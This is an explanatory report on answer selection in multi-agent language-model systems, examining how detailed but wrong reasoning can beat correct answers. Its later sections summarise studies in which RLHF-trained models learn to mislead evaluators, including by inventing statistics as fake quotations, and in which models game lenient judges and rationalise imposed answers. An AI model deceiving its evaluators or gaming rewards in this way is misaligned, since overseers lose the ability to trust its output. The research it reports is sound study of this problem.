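# How a coordinating model can prefer detailed wrong reasoning to a correct answer

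## How agent systems choose one answer from several

In a multi-agent system, several language models, or several copies of one model, work on the same job. Each one is called an agent and has its own instructions and often tools such as web search. Some systems split a job into parts and give each agent a different one. Others give every agent the same question, then turn the answers into a single reply. The coordinating model, or orchestrator, is the program or model that hands out the question and returns that reply. The selector is whatever makes the final choice. It may be the coordinating model, a separate model, a vote or a fixed rule.

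Asking four agents costs roughly four times as much as asking one. Developers accept the cost because a language model picks its words partly at random, so a mistake in one attempt may not recur in the next, and because different models are good at different things. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave four models three sets of test questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on graduate-level science and on reasoning about stories, while GPT-5 did best on following instructions. A system combining all four models outscored each of them on two of the three sets, but the margins (1.5 and 0.6 percentage points) were too small to rule out chance. Users of the combined system did not need to know in advance which model would be strongest.

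The benefit of choosing among several answers depends on the agents being different. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studied the related problem of sending each question to one agent, and showed that choosing the agent carefully helps only where agents differ in accuracy or cost. Much the same is true of choosing among finished answers, because a selector has nothing to choose between if four agents always agree.

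### One question, three steps

In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the work of an agent system into generation, interaction among agents and final selection. We can illustrate this with a well-known puzzle and invented agents. A farmer has 100 kg of potatoes that are 99% water by weight. They dry until they are 98% water. What do they weigh now? The correct answer is 50 kg, because the potatoes contain 1 kg of solid matter, which was 1% of the total weight and is now 2%.

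In the generation step, each of four agents works alone and returns a candidate, which is an answer with its justification. Agents 1 and 2 answer 50 kg and add one line about the 1 kg of solids. Agents 3 and 4 answer 99 kg and give a longer explanation. They write that the potatoes start with 99 kg of water and 1 kg of solids, that one percentage point of 100 kg is 1 kg, and that removing that much water leaves 98 kg of water and 1 kg of solids. The arithmetic is tidy, but 98 kg of water in 99 kg of potatoes is still about 99% water.

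A justification is only the text that comes with an answer. It does not necessarily describe the process that produced the answer, and a correct answer can have a faulty justification.

Some systems add a discussion step between generation and selection, in which the agents read one another's candidates and may answer again, perhaps for several rounds. Agent 3 might notice the disagreement and find its mistake, or agent 2 might abandon its correct answer for the one with the longer argument. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies of systems that include this step.

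If no agent changes its answer, the selector receives two answers of 50 kg and two of 99 kg, and it has to report one weight.

### The main kinds of selector

| Selector | What it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Answers only | Counts the agents behind each answer |
| Judge that picks | Answers with justifications | Names one winning candidate |
| Judge that ranks | Justifications, with or without the answers attached | Puts all candidates in order |
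| Votes cast by the agents | Answers with justifications | Counts the agents' choices after they have read the candidates |
| Synthesis | Answers with justifications, often the whole discussion | Writes a new answer from several candidates |

Majority vote is the most common rule in research on debate between agents. Motger and colleagues found it in 46.4% of the 97 designs that set out a formal rule. Variants give some agents' votes more weight, average numerical answers, or continue the discussion until everyone agrees. The argument for majority voting goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If three agents each have a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question and err independently, the majority is right 78% of the time, and larger groups are right more often.

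Voting is less reliable when agents' mistakes aren't independent, and models with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) offers indirect evidence from 57,477 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' replies. Pairs from the same model family tied 34.9% of the time, compared with 28.8% for pairs from different families. Voting also requires answers that can match. Four agents may agree on "50 kg", but four essays will never be word for word the same, so a vote has nothing obvious to count. In the potato example, the vote ends in a tie, and an arbitrary rule such as the order of the agents has to settle it.

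A judge is a language model that rates, ranks or chooses among candidates. Of the 151 debate designs that Motger and colleagues classified, 39.1% used a judge to make the final decision, which typically reads the full record of the debate. In December 2025, Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, introduced a judge. After several agents finish the same programming task, the judge recommends one solution and explains the choice in a comment.

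A ranking judge orders all the candidates, so a later rule can combine the ranking with how often each answer appears. Ji and colleagues tested a judge that received the question and eight anonymous justifications in shuffled order. They withheld the answer each agent had selected, though it is often clear from the justification.

In some systems, each agent reads the rival candidates and then votes for one, which may not be its own. This differs from a majority vote, in which each agent's own answer counts as its vote and no agent reads the others' answers. The project page of MassGen (2026), a framework that developers can install, describes the full cycle. Every agent works on the whole problem, sees and criticises the others' work, and can revise its own. When the agents judge that one answer is strong enough, they vote, and the winning answer becomes the output.

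In synthesis, a system combines the work of several agents instead of picking one agent's answer. xAI sells access to a model that works this way, described in its documentation page *Multi Agent*, last updated in November 2026. Either 4 or 16 specialised agents discuss a query, each contributing reasoning and findings, and a leader agent combines the discussion into the final answer. By default the user receives only the leader's answer and tool calls, so they would normally have no way of knowing if the leader dropped a correct answer from another agent.

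A system can also use these methods in sequence. In the system that Tian and colleagues tested, the agents vote, and the winning agent then reads all the candidate answers and the voters' reasons before writing the final answer. A system may instead leave the decision to a person. Microsoft offers early-access users of its Copilot assistant a mode called Model Council, which keeps the full reports of GPT and Claude agents, adds a summary of where they agree and differ, and lets the user choose.

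### Oracle accuracy and the selection gap

Final accuracy alone does not show whether a system never found the right answer or found it and then rejected it. Two other quantities distinguish these cases.

Suppose four agents answer ten questions. On nine of the ten, at least one agent is correct. The system reports a correct answer on seven. Oracle accuracy is the share of questions with at least one correct candidate, here 90%. The name refers to an imaginary selector that always recognises a correct candidate when there is one. The selection gap is oracle accuracy minus the accuracy of the reported answers:

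selection gap = 90% − 70% = 20 percentage points

Oracle accuracy is the highest accuracy a rule can reach if it only selects among the candidates. Synthesis can in principle exceed it, because the new text may contain a correct answer that no agent gave. But synthesis can also produce a wrong answer when every candidate was correct.

A gap of 20 points is easier to judge beside what a random pick would achieve. Say the four agents get 8, 6, 6 and 4 of the ten questions right. A random pick from their answers is then correct 60% of the time on average. Maryanskyy and colleagues define selector quality, *s*, as the part of the distance between a random pick and a perfect one that the selector covers:

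*s* = (reported − random) / (oracle − random) = (70 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 1/3

The best agent scores 80% alone, so by the same arithmetic the group beats it only if selector quality exceeds (80 − 60) / (90 − 60), or two thirds. The selector in this invented example has a quality of one third, so the system runs four agents and does worse than the best one would alone.

Agent systems can fail to report many of the correct answers their agents produce. On the graduate science questions that Tian and colleagues used, at least one agent was correct 95.5% of the time, but the system reported the correct answer 87.4% of the time, a gap of 8.1 points. Ji and colleagues measured gaps of 13 to 14 points on 2,450 medical questions. They counted a question as recoverable if any agent's initial response was right, so these gaps include correct answers that agents abandoned during discussion as well as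 those that a selector passed over.

A selector cannot realistically close the whole gap between its accuracy and oracle accuracy, because some correct candidates are lucky guesses. If four agents guess independently on a question with four options, there is a 68% chance that at least one picks the right option. A correct guess raises oracle accuracy, but the selector has no good reason to prefer it.

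### Why selectors read justifications

When a task comes with a test, a program can run a candidate's code or check its proof, so the candidate's wording hardly matters. Ji and colleagues describe language-model judges as the scalable alternative for tasks without such a check. Cursor's judge falls between these two approaches. According to the company's staff, it analyses the logic of each solution and explores the codebase to confirm that the solution is correct.

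Most questions given to an agent system have no answer key or test, so the selector has only the number of agents who gave each answer and what they wrote. The count doesn't help when there is a tie, when every answer is worded differently, or when several agents make the same mistake. In those cases, the selector has only the reasoning to go on. A good justification can show where a rival answer went wrong, as the line about the solid kilogram does for anyone who follows it through.

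A judge can also try to solve the question itself, but it is then one more agent, open to the same errors as the rest. Ji and colleagues took 713 sets of eight candidates in which the correct ones were in the minority, and measured how often a judge placed a correct candidate above a wrong one, where chance is 50%. The judge did so 65.4% of the time when it saw only the answers, so it was evidently using some knowledge of its own. The rate was 65.5% with only the justifications and 68.4% with both, so the justifications helped only a little on these difficult sets.

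Selectors may also favor a justification because of qualities other than correctness. In a case study of an early version of MassGen, three agents answered a question about which AI had won the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. One agent switched its vote to a rival's answer because the added detail made it "more comprehensive". MassGen's developers present this as a success in which accuracy was the baseline and comprehensiveness and clarity decided the winner. That is reasonable when all the answers are accurate, but the selector usually cannot verify this independently.

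### The failure, stated precisely

The failure at issue here has three conditions:

1. At least one candidate gives the correct answer.
2. The selector returns a wrong answer.
3. The wrong candidate's justification tipped the choice. With the same answers, and the same number of agents behind each, the selector would have returned the correct answer if that justification had been absent or no fuller than its rival's.

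The third condition is the hardest to establish. If a judge returns 99 kg from the four potato candidates, the first two conditions are met, but the judge may have favoured whichever candidate came first, or text that resembled its own. Ji and colleagues list both among the known biases of such judges. To test whether the detail affected the choice, an experimenter can cut every justification to one line, keep everything else the same and ask again. Because a judge's verdict can vary from run to run, the experimenter needs to compare how often it returns 99 kg over many trials of each version.

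Losing to a majority is a different failure. If agents 2, 3 and 4 had all answered 99 kg, agent 1's correct answer would be outnumbered, and a majority vote would return 99 kg regardless of the reasoning anyone had written. The two failures are harder to tell apart when agents vote after reading each other's answers. Agent 2 might begin with 50 kg, read the longer argument and vote for 99 kg, so that the correct answer loses by three votes to one. The final tally would look like an ordinary majority even though the longer argument had produced it. The third condition therefore depends on how many agents gave each answer before they read the others.

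If all four agents had answered 99 kg, the error would have come from generation, and no rule that only chooses among their answers could have fixed it. Tian and colleagues found that no agent was correct in 36% of the errors they recorded on the science questions. The remaining 64% make up the selection gap, which combines all the cases where a correct answer was passed over, whether because a majority gave a different answer, a wrong answer had a persuasive justification, or something else misled the selector.

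A single error can have more than one of these causes. Tian and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about which stars a spectrograph could detect. The correct agent was outnumbered three to one and also lost to an analysis that the system rated as more comprehensive.

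## The reported case: a question about a spectrograph

The spectrograph question is one of two that Tian and colleagues describe in detail. They label the case "Analysis Quality Over Answer Correctness" and conclude that detailed but incorrect reasoning can mislead a group of agents. The case is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the published account contradicts itself and another paper that used the same question lists a different answer as correct.

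### How the agents choose an answer

The study, from September 2025, used four leading models of the time: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model ran one agent. The agents worked without waiting for one another. At every step, an agent had to either submit a new answer or vote for an existing one, which could be its own, and give a reason.

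A new answer cancels all earlier votes. The other agents must then review the updated set of answers and vote again, so that the group does not settle on one before every agent has seen the alternatives.

After all four agents have answered and voted, a program counts the votes, and the winning agent writes the final reply. Tian and colleagues describe the winner as the agent with a majority, but their formula picks the agent with the most votes, so two of the four votes can be enough. If agents tie, the one listed first in the system's settings wins. In the standard version of the experiment, agents tied on 28 of the 198 science questions (14.1%).

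The coordinating program tracks the agents and counts their votes. It does not read justifications, so any preference for one analysis over another has to come from the agents. Votes go to agents, not to answers. If three agents gave the same answer and each voted for itself, their answer would have three votes in total, but no single agent would have more than one.

In the standard version, the agents saw labels such as "agent1" instead of model names and could not see votes already cast. Other versions showed them either the model names or the votes.

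Reading rival answers can help an agent. In the other question that Tian and colleagues describe, the agents had to find the distance to a quasar, the very bright core of a remote galaxy. Claude Sonnet 4 first calculated 6 billion parsecs (a parsec is about 3.26 light-years). After reading two rivals' answers, about 6.1 billion and about 8.95 billion, it recalculated and got 8 billion, which was correct. Three of the four agents eventually chose that answer.

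### Sixteen lost answers

Tian and colleagues tested the system on three sets of questions. GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. IFEval measures how many explicit instructions a reply follows, and MuSR asks about murder mysteries and other stories.

| Percentage correct | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | MuSR |
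|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 85.4 | 84.7 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5 | 84.8 | 87.4 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.9 | 66.0 | 69.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.2 | 63.6 | 62.8 |
| All four together | 87.4 | 88.0 | 68.3 |

On GPQA-Diamond, the system's 87.4% means it answered 173 questions correctly, three more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did alone. If the two were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 63% of the time. On MuSR, the system did slightly worse than both Gemini and GPT-5, again by a margin that could easily be due to chance. It clearly beat Claude Sonnet 4 on all three sets.

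The 173 correct answers leave 25 errors. Oracle accuracy was 95.5%, or 189 questions, so no agent had the right answer on nine questions. The other 16 errors make up the selection gap. Tian and colleagues report that two or more agents were correct in 31% of these, or 5 of the 16. Only one agent was correct in the remaining 11.

That agent may have lost to the other three, if they all made the same mistake. The five questions with more than one correct agent are harder to explain this way. When two of four agents are correct, counting their answers gives a tie at worst. For a wrong answer to get three of the four votes, at least one agent that had been right must have changed its answer or voted for another agent's. Something in the exchange must have caused this, possibly a persuasive justification. Questions with more than one correct agent made up a larger part of the selection gap on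 the other two sets, at 55% on IFEval and 53% on MuSR.

The spectrograph question, as Tian and colleagues describe it, is one of the 11 with a single correct agent.

### Counting the stars

The question is how many of six listed stars ESPRESSO could detect when attached to one of the 8-metre telescopes at Paranal Observatory in Chile. ESPRESSO is a spectrograph, an instrument that spreads starlight by wavelength. To count as detectable, a star must reach a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 10 per binned pixel in a one-hour exposure. A binned pixel is a small group of neighbouring detector pixels that the electronics read as one. The possible answers are 2, 3, 4 and 5.

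Two of the stars are Canopus and Polaris. The other four are invented stars above the equator, all with an absolute magnitude of 15 but at different distances. Magnitudes run backwards, so a higher number means a fainter star, and a difference of 5 means 100 times less light. Absolute magnitude *M* is how bright a star would look from 10 parsecs away. Its apparent magnitude *m*, from *d* parsecs away, is

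*m* = *M* + 5 log₁₀(*d*/10)

For the star at 200 parsecs, this gives 15 + 5 log₁₀(20), or 21.5.

A benchmark in the *ESPRESSO User Manual* (Jones and Sedaghati, 2023) lets us estimate which stars are bright enough. In a one-minute exposure, a star of magnitude 8 reaches a signal-to-noise ratio of about 100. The ratio grows with the square root of the light collected. A star of magnitude 15 is about 630 times fainter, but a one-hour exposure is 60 times longer, so its ratio is roughly 100 × √(60/630), or 31.

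| Star | Apparent magnitude | Estimated signal-to-noise ratio after one hour | Detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented star at 5 parsecs | 13.5 | 60 | Yes |
| Invented star at 10 parsecs | 15.0 | 31 | Yes |
| Invented star at 50 parsecs | 18.5 | 6 | No |
| Invented star at 200 parsecs | 21.5 | 1.5 | No |
| Polaris | 2.0 | None, as it never rises | No |
| Canopus | −0.7 | Depends on the length of each exposure | Disputed |

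These estimates ignore detector noise and light from the night sky, which would make the faint stars even harder to detect. Combining pairs of pixels along the spectrum would raise the signal-to-noise ratio for the star at 50 parsecs, but only to about 9. Polaris is almost directly above the North Pole, so it never rises at Paranal, which is about 25 degrees south of the equator.

That leaves two detectable stars, plus Canopus if it counts. The answer is therefore either 2 or 3.

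### Too much light

Canopus is the second-brightest star in the night sky and rises high above Paranal, but it may be too bright for the ESPRESSO spectrograph. Each detector pixel turns light into electrons, and its reading becomes unreliable if it collects too many. Jones and Sedaghati put the limit for ESPRESSO at 55,000 electrons per pixel.

We can use the same benchmark to estimate how many electrons the detector would collect in an hour on Canopus. A signal-to-noise ratio of 100 corresponds to about 10,000 electrons at each point of the spectrum, and Canopus is about 3,000 times as bright as the benchmark star. Over an hour, each point would collect 1.8 billion electrons. These would be spread over about 18 pixels, so each pixel would receive about 100 million, well over a thousand times the limit, and would pass the limit after about two seconds. Claude Sonnet 4 was therefore right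 that Canopus would saturate the detector in a continuous one-hour exposure.

Astronomers avoid this by taking shorter exposures. *ESPRESSO at VLT* (2021), by the instrument's builders, explains that bright targets saturate the detector quickly and need short exposures, and that an observation can consist of several. By the estimate above, a one-second exposure of Canopus would stay within the limit and give a signal-to-noise ratio of about 700. Reading out the detector takes 45 seconds in the mode for bright stars, according to *Instrument Description and Performance*, a page from the European Southern Observatory, which runs the telescopes. Even with that delay, an astronomer could fit more than 70 such exposures into an hour.

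So the answer depends on what a one-hour exposure means. If the shutter has to stay open for the whole hour, Canopus saturates the detector and the answer is 2. If the hour is the observing time available, Canopus is the easiest star on the list to observe and the answer is 3. The question sets a minimum signal-to-noise ratio and does not mention saturation, which slightly favours 3, but both readings are reasonable.

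### Two papers with different correct answers

Tian and colleagues give 2 as the correct answer. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same GPQA question but marks option B as correct. Its agents' messages show that B stands for three stars, including Canopus, and that C stands for two. The two papers list the options in different orders, but their answers still differ in number, so they cannot both have reported GPQA's answer key correctly.

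The account by Tian and colleagues contains a contradiction that makes 3 the more likely answer in the key. They write that Claude Sonnet 4 noticed the saturation problem and answered 2, while the other three agents overlooked it and answered 3. The system then chose Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave 3 as its final answer. But the voter they quote in support of Gemini praises it for ruling out Polaris and two faint stars and, above all, for seeing that Canopus would overload the detector. Ruling out those four of the six stars leaves two, so the voter was praising Gemini for reasoning that leads to 2 and for noticing the problem it had supposedly missed.

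The account would be consistent if the researchers swapped the two answers when they wrote up the case. The system would then have reported 2 because of the saturation argument, and the benchmark would have marked it wrong because the answer in its key is 3. This is only an inference. The voter may instead have mistakenly credited Gemini with Claude's point, or Gemini may have adopted it in a later answer after reading Claude's.

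Whether the case is a good example depends on which version is true. If the key is 3 and the system answered 3, as the paper reports, the system was right, Claude was wrong, and there was no failure to explain. If the key is 3 and the system answered 2, a more elaborate justification did beat the expected answer. But the justification's main point is true of the instrument, and the justification counts as wrong only because the question's author did not apply that point, so this would be a poor example of convincing but false reasoning. The example works as Tian and colleagues intended only if the key is 2.

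### What else could have decided the vote

Even if the key is 2, the case does not show that the quality of the reasoning decided the outcome. Three of the four agents had answered 3, so a majority vote would have returned 3 without any explanations.

Under the actual rule, votes went to individual agents, so the three could have split theirs and let Claude win. But each had already answered 3, which gave it a reason to vote for an agent that agreed, regardless of how well any of them argued. Tian and colleagues do not report how many votes each agent received, so we can't tell whether the contest was close.

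The quoted vote is the only direct evidence that reasoning mattered. The voter called Gemini's reasoning the "most accurate and comprehensive", so it at least considered how the answers were argued. But this is one agent's explanation of one vote, and it may not be the real reason for the choice.

Taken at face value, the explanation suggests that the voter confused two agents rather than being persuaded by a wrong analysis. It gave the most weight to the saturation argument, which is correct if the answer key is 2, so it would have picked the right reason but attributed it to the wrong agent. Shortening the justifications might still help, because the voter would have less text to mix up.

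The last step of the procedure could also have caused the error. The winning agent writes the final reply after reading all the answers, so it can change the answer that the others voted for. If Gemini had switched to 2 before the vote and then returned to 3 in its final reply, the agents would have chosen correctly and the error would have arisen in the synthesis.

### The same question with nine agents

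The run that Del Giudice and colleagues describe is a useful comparison because they attribute a similar outcome to a different cause. They studied whether agents cooperate less well when they know which company or group made each other's models. Nine agents from three model families discussed the spectrograph question. In each round, every agent stated its answer, voted for a representative and sent a message to two others. An agent needed seven votes to win, and the winner's answer became the group's answer.

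One agent, running Alibaba's model Qwen, began with 3, the correct answer according to this paper's answer key, but voted for another Qwen agent that had answered 2, remarking that "Qwen models are usually reliable". In the next round, two Qwen agents sent it messages giving 2 as the answer, and one of them argued that Canopus would saturate the detector. The agent switched to 2 and repeated the saturation argument in its justification. The group eventually elected the agent that this one had voted for, with seven votes out of nine, and answered 2.

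Del Giudice and colleagues attribute this to the family label, which they think influenced first whom the agent supported and then what it answered. The agent's remark about Qwen models supports that reading. But two peers also agreed with each other, and one of them gave the agent a specific technical argument it had not used before. The label, the argument or the peers' agreement could have changed its answer.

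The agent's original justification for 3 wasn't sound either. The agent claimed that ESPRESSO reaches a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 in an hour only for stars of about magnitude 15 or brighter. According to the manual's benchmark, the limit is closer to 17. The mistake didn't change the answer because none of the listed stars falls between the two values. A judge checking the justification line by line could have found a real error and rejected an answer that matched the key.

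Del Giudice and colleagues have better evidence for their explanation than this one run. They put all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions to groups that could see the family labels and to groups that could not. Groups of nine agents answered 81.8% correctly without the labels and 75.0% with them. Because the researchers varied the labels, the comparison supports the claim that labels reduce accuracy on average, but it doesn't show what happened in the run about the stars.

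Tian and colleagues offer no such comparison for the effect of detailed reasoning. They did not, for example, shorten Gemini's justification and repeat the vote with the same four answers. Their case raises the possibility that a more detailed wrong analysis can be chosen over a correct answer, but the three-to-one majority, a confused voter or a change in the final reply could also explain the result. The five GPQA-Diamond questions on which at least two agents were correct would be better for studying this effect, because a wrong answer could have won on numbers alone only through a tie-break.

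## Where detailed but wrong reasoning comes from

Language models do produce detailed wrong arguments, though the spectrograph case doesn't establish whether one won the vote. A model can build such an argument on an early mistake or write one to justify an answer it has already chosen. Training can also teach it to write text that evaluators approve of, whether or not the answer is right.

### One false step and many sound ones

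A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the question and everything written so far. A false statement near the beginning therefore affects what follows. In the potato puzzle, the false statement is that going from 99% to 98% water means losing 1 kg. The subtraction after it is correct, so a reader who checks only that part will find nothing wrong.

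In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" was. The model first placed the song on the wrong album. It then suggested that the girl might be a fan who took part in the video, named her as Amanda Kessel, wrote that it should make sure, and confirmed the name without any new evidence. The expected answer was Lisa Stelly. Tu and colleagues trace the error to the wrong album, but the name doesn't follow from the album. The guess about a fan probably contributed more to the wrong answer, because the model soon treated it as a fact.

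Models sometimes notice a mistake and turn back, but early mistakes are hard to undo. *Re²* (2026) tested this by having a model continue from the opening portions of its own responses. For most responses that had ended in a wrong answer, the first 20% was enough to cause a marked drop in accuracy, and longer portions caused a larger drop. A mistake can do harm even after the model abandons it. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) cut the failed attempts out of reasoning that had led to wrong answers, and accuracy rose substantially.

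More detailed reasoning also has more places to go wrong. If an argument depends on all its steps and each has a 95% chance of being right, ten steps are all correct 60% of the time, and twenty steps only 36% of the time. But steps that check earlier work make an argument more reliable, so its reliability can't be judged from the number of steps alone.

### Justifications written after the answer

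A model can also settle on an answer before its written reasoning reaches one. To test for this, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the final answer from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. If the probe succeeds using activations from before the model has written any reasoning, the model was already leaning towards that answer.

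Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five small models and four kinds of two-choice question. They measured how often the probe scored a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where chance is 0.5. The figure was about 0.99 or higher for questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 for sports, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logic puzzles. Written reasoning also helped most on the logic puzzles, raising the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B from 65.4% to 89.6%. The models seem to have worked out much of the answer to these puzzles as they wrote.

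Cox and colleagues tested whether the early leaning affects the answer by altering the activations to push models from a correct answer towards the wrong one. One model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible. After the change, it called the sentence plausible, and its reasoning stated that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the models stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that did not follow. A selector could catch the second kind of error by checking the logic, but the Messi argument is logically valid, and its only error is the false claim about his sport.

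This experiment shows that models can invent support for an imposed answer, but it doesn't measure how often they do so unprompted. The researchers also kept pushing while the models wrote their final answers, which may have changed some answers directly. They had little success changing the answers of a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two other reasoning models, although they studied a different decision, whether to use a software tool. A probe could predict the decision before the reasoning began, with a score above 0.9 on the same scale. Pushing on the activations at the strongest settings reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, and the reasoning often justified the new decision. In one example, a model was asked to play a song when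 its only tool set the volume. Its original response was that it couldn't play music. After the push, its reasoning led to setting the volume to 100.

How much of its reasoning a model writes after settling on an answer depends on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, without pushing them towards any answer. At each point in the reasoning, it compared what a probe could predict from the model's activations with what another model could infer from the text alone. On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall, the probe could often identify the final answer long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, the harder science test that includes the spectrograph question, DeepSeek-R1's text revealed the answer at almost the same rate as its activations did. GPT-OSS showed a larger mismatch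 on GPQA-Diamond, but it was only about half the size of its mismatch on MMLU.

A justification written after the answer was chosen can still be sound. Mathematicians often write up a proof after they have found the result, and readers can still check it. But a model that can justify any answer it gives will write a fluent justification whether the answer is right or wrong, so a good-looking argument gives a selector weaker evidence that the answer is right.

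### Training that rewards approval

After learning to predict text, most chat models are trained further on people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare responses, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the chat model learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. If people miss certain errors, training can reward responses that contain them.

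*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two models of about 7 billion parameters each, which was small even then. One read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge output from before and after RLHF. The readers had three minutes per answer, the students had ten minutes per program, and both groups earned bonuses for correct judgments.

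| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the training, evaluators' approval rose but accuracy barely changed. The reading model had invented evidence before the training, but much of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. The evidence it invented afterwards was more convincing. On a question about open-access publishing, it presented made-up economic statistics as quotations, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Its arguments also no longer contained contradictions. Programs written after the training were harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own, which wrong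 programs often passed.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

More recent studies replace the human evaluators with a language model. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train on the results. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Models from other families also accepted more of the wrong answers, so the effect was not limited to the model that produced them. When a comparison run rewarded answers for matching the answer key instead, acceptance did not rise in this way and accuracy improved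 slightly.

By Zhou's figures, the judge accepted 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones before the training, so an accepted answer was right about 28% of the time, compared with 21% for all answers. After the training, the judge still accepted about 96% of correct answers but also accepted 91% of wrong ones, so an accepted answer was right about 21% of the time, hardly more often than an answer picked at random.

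Zhou deliberately made this an extreme case by preventing the model from reasoning step by step, which kept its accuracy low. When the model could reason normally, its accuracy was 76% or more and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 to 13 percentage points. The wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average, so a model can learn to be convincing without learning to write more.

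This kind of training can damage the reasoning itself if taken far enough. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was rewarded according to an evaluator's answers to questions about its work. The model improved at first, but later its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising, and its reasoning became formulaic and detached from the task. Including known answers for 1% of the training questions prevented the collapse.

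A lenient judge can also discourage a model from admitting ignorance. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) trained models that could either answer a factual question or say "I don't know". One judge accepted 70–80% of their answers before training, including many wrong ones, and the models trained on its verdicts learned to answer every question. In an agent system, such a model would supply a wrong answer where a more cautious model would have supplied none.

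### Whether length is evidence of correctness

Whether longer reasoning is a sign of more care depends on which answers are compared. Models write more on hard questions and also make more mistakes on them, so across a whole test, long reasoning can go with wrong answers even if the extra length doesn't cause the mistakes. A selector compares only answers to the same question.

In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) collected 20 responses per question from each of four reasoning models, on GPQA-Diamond and on 90 problems from three mathematics contests. The models produced up to 2.9 times as much reasoning on the hardest third of the contest problems as on the easiest third. The researchers also compared each model's shortest, longest and randomly chosen responses to the same question.

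| Percentage correct | Maths: shortest | Maths: random | Maths: longest | GPQA: shortest | GPQA: random | GPQA: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 | 69.1 | 65.1 | 57.6 |
| R1-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 | 64.7 | 63.7 | 54.5 |
| R1-670B | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 63.1 |

The longest response did worst in every case. The advantage of the shortest response over a random one is less certain, because it is often only a few points and the mathematics results come from 90 problems. Length was also a poor guide to correctness on the hardest third of the GPQA questions, where correct and incorrect responses were about equally long.

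Later studies mostly agree that longer responses to the same question are less likely to be right. Feng and colleagues found this for most of the ten models they tested, in both mathematics and science, after adjusting for differences between questions. *Re²* found the same pattern with 128 responses per problem. But *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that very short responses can also be less accurate. On questions that a model sometimes gets right, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of its correct responses, and fell for responses much shorter than that. Length made little difference to accuracy on the easiest and hardest questions.

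The pattern also varies between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted answers to 500 mathematics problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93.3% in its best groups to 44.4% in the group with the longest answers. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell much less, and Qwen3's barely fell. The study compared answers to different problems, so part of DeepSeek-R1's decline may reflect harder problems getting longer answers.

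*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that raising the "reasoning effort" setting on GPT-5 Mini and on Gemini and Claude models made them write more but did not make them significantly more accurate on multiple-choice questions.

This evidence doesn't justify a selector in treating length as a sign of quality, as judges often do, or in always choosing the shortest candidate. The comparisons within a question used responses from one model at a time, while an agent system may compare a terse model with a wordy one. They also measured the length of the working before the answer, but the justification a selector reads may be a much shorter summary, whose length may not depend on the length of the working.

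### Better-rated reasoning without better returns

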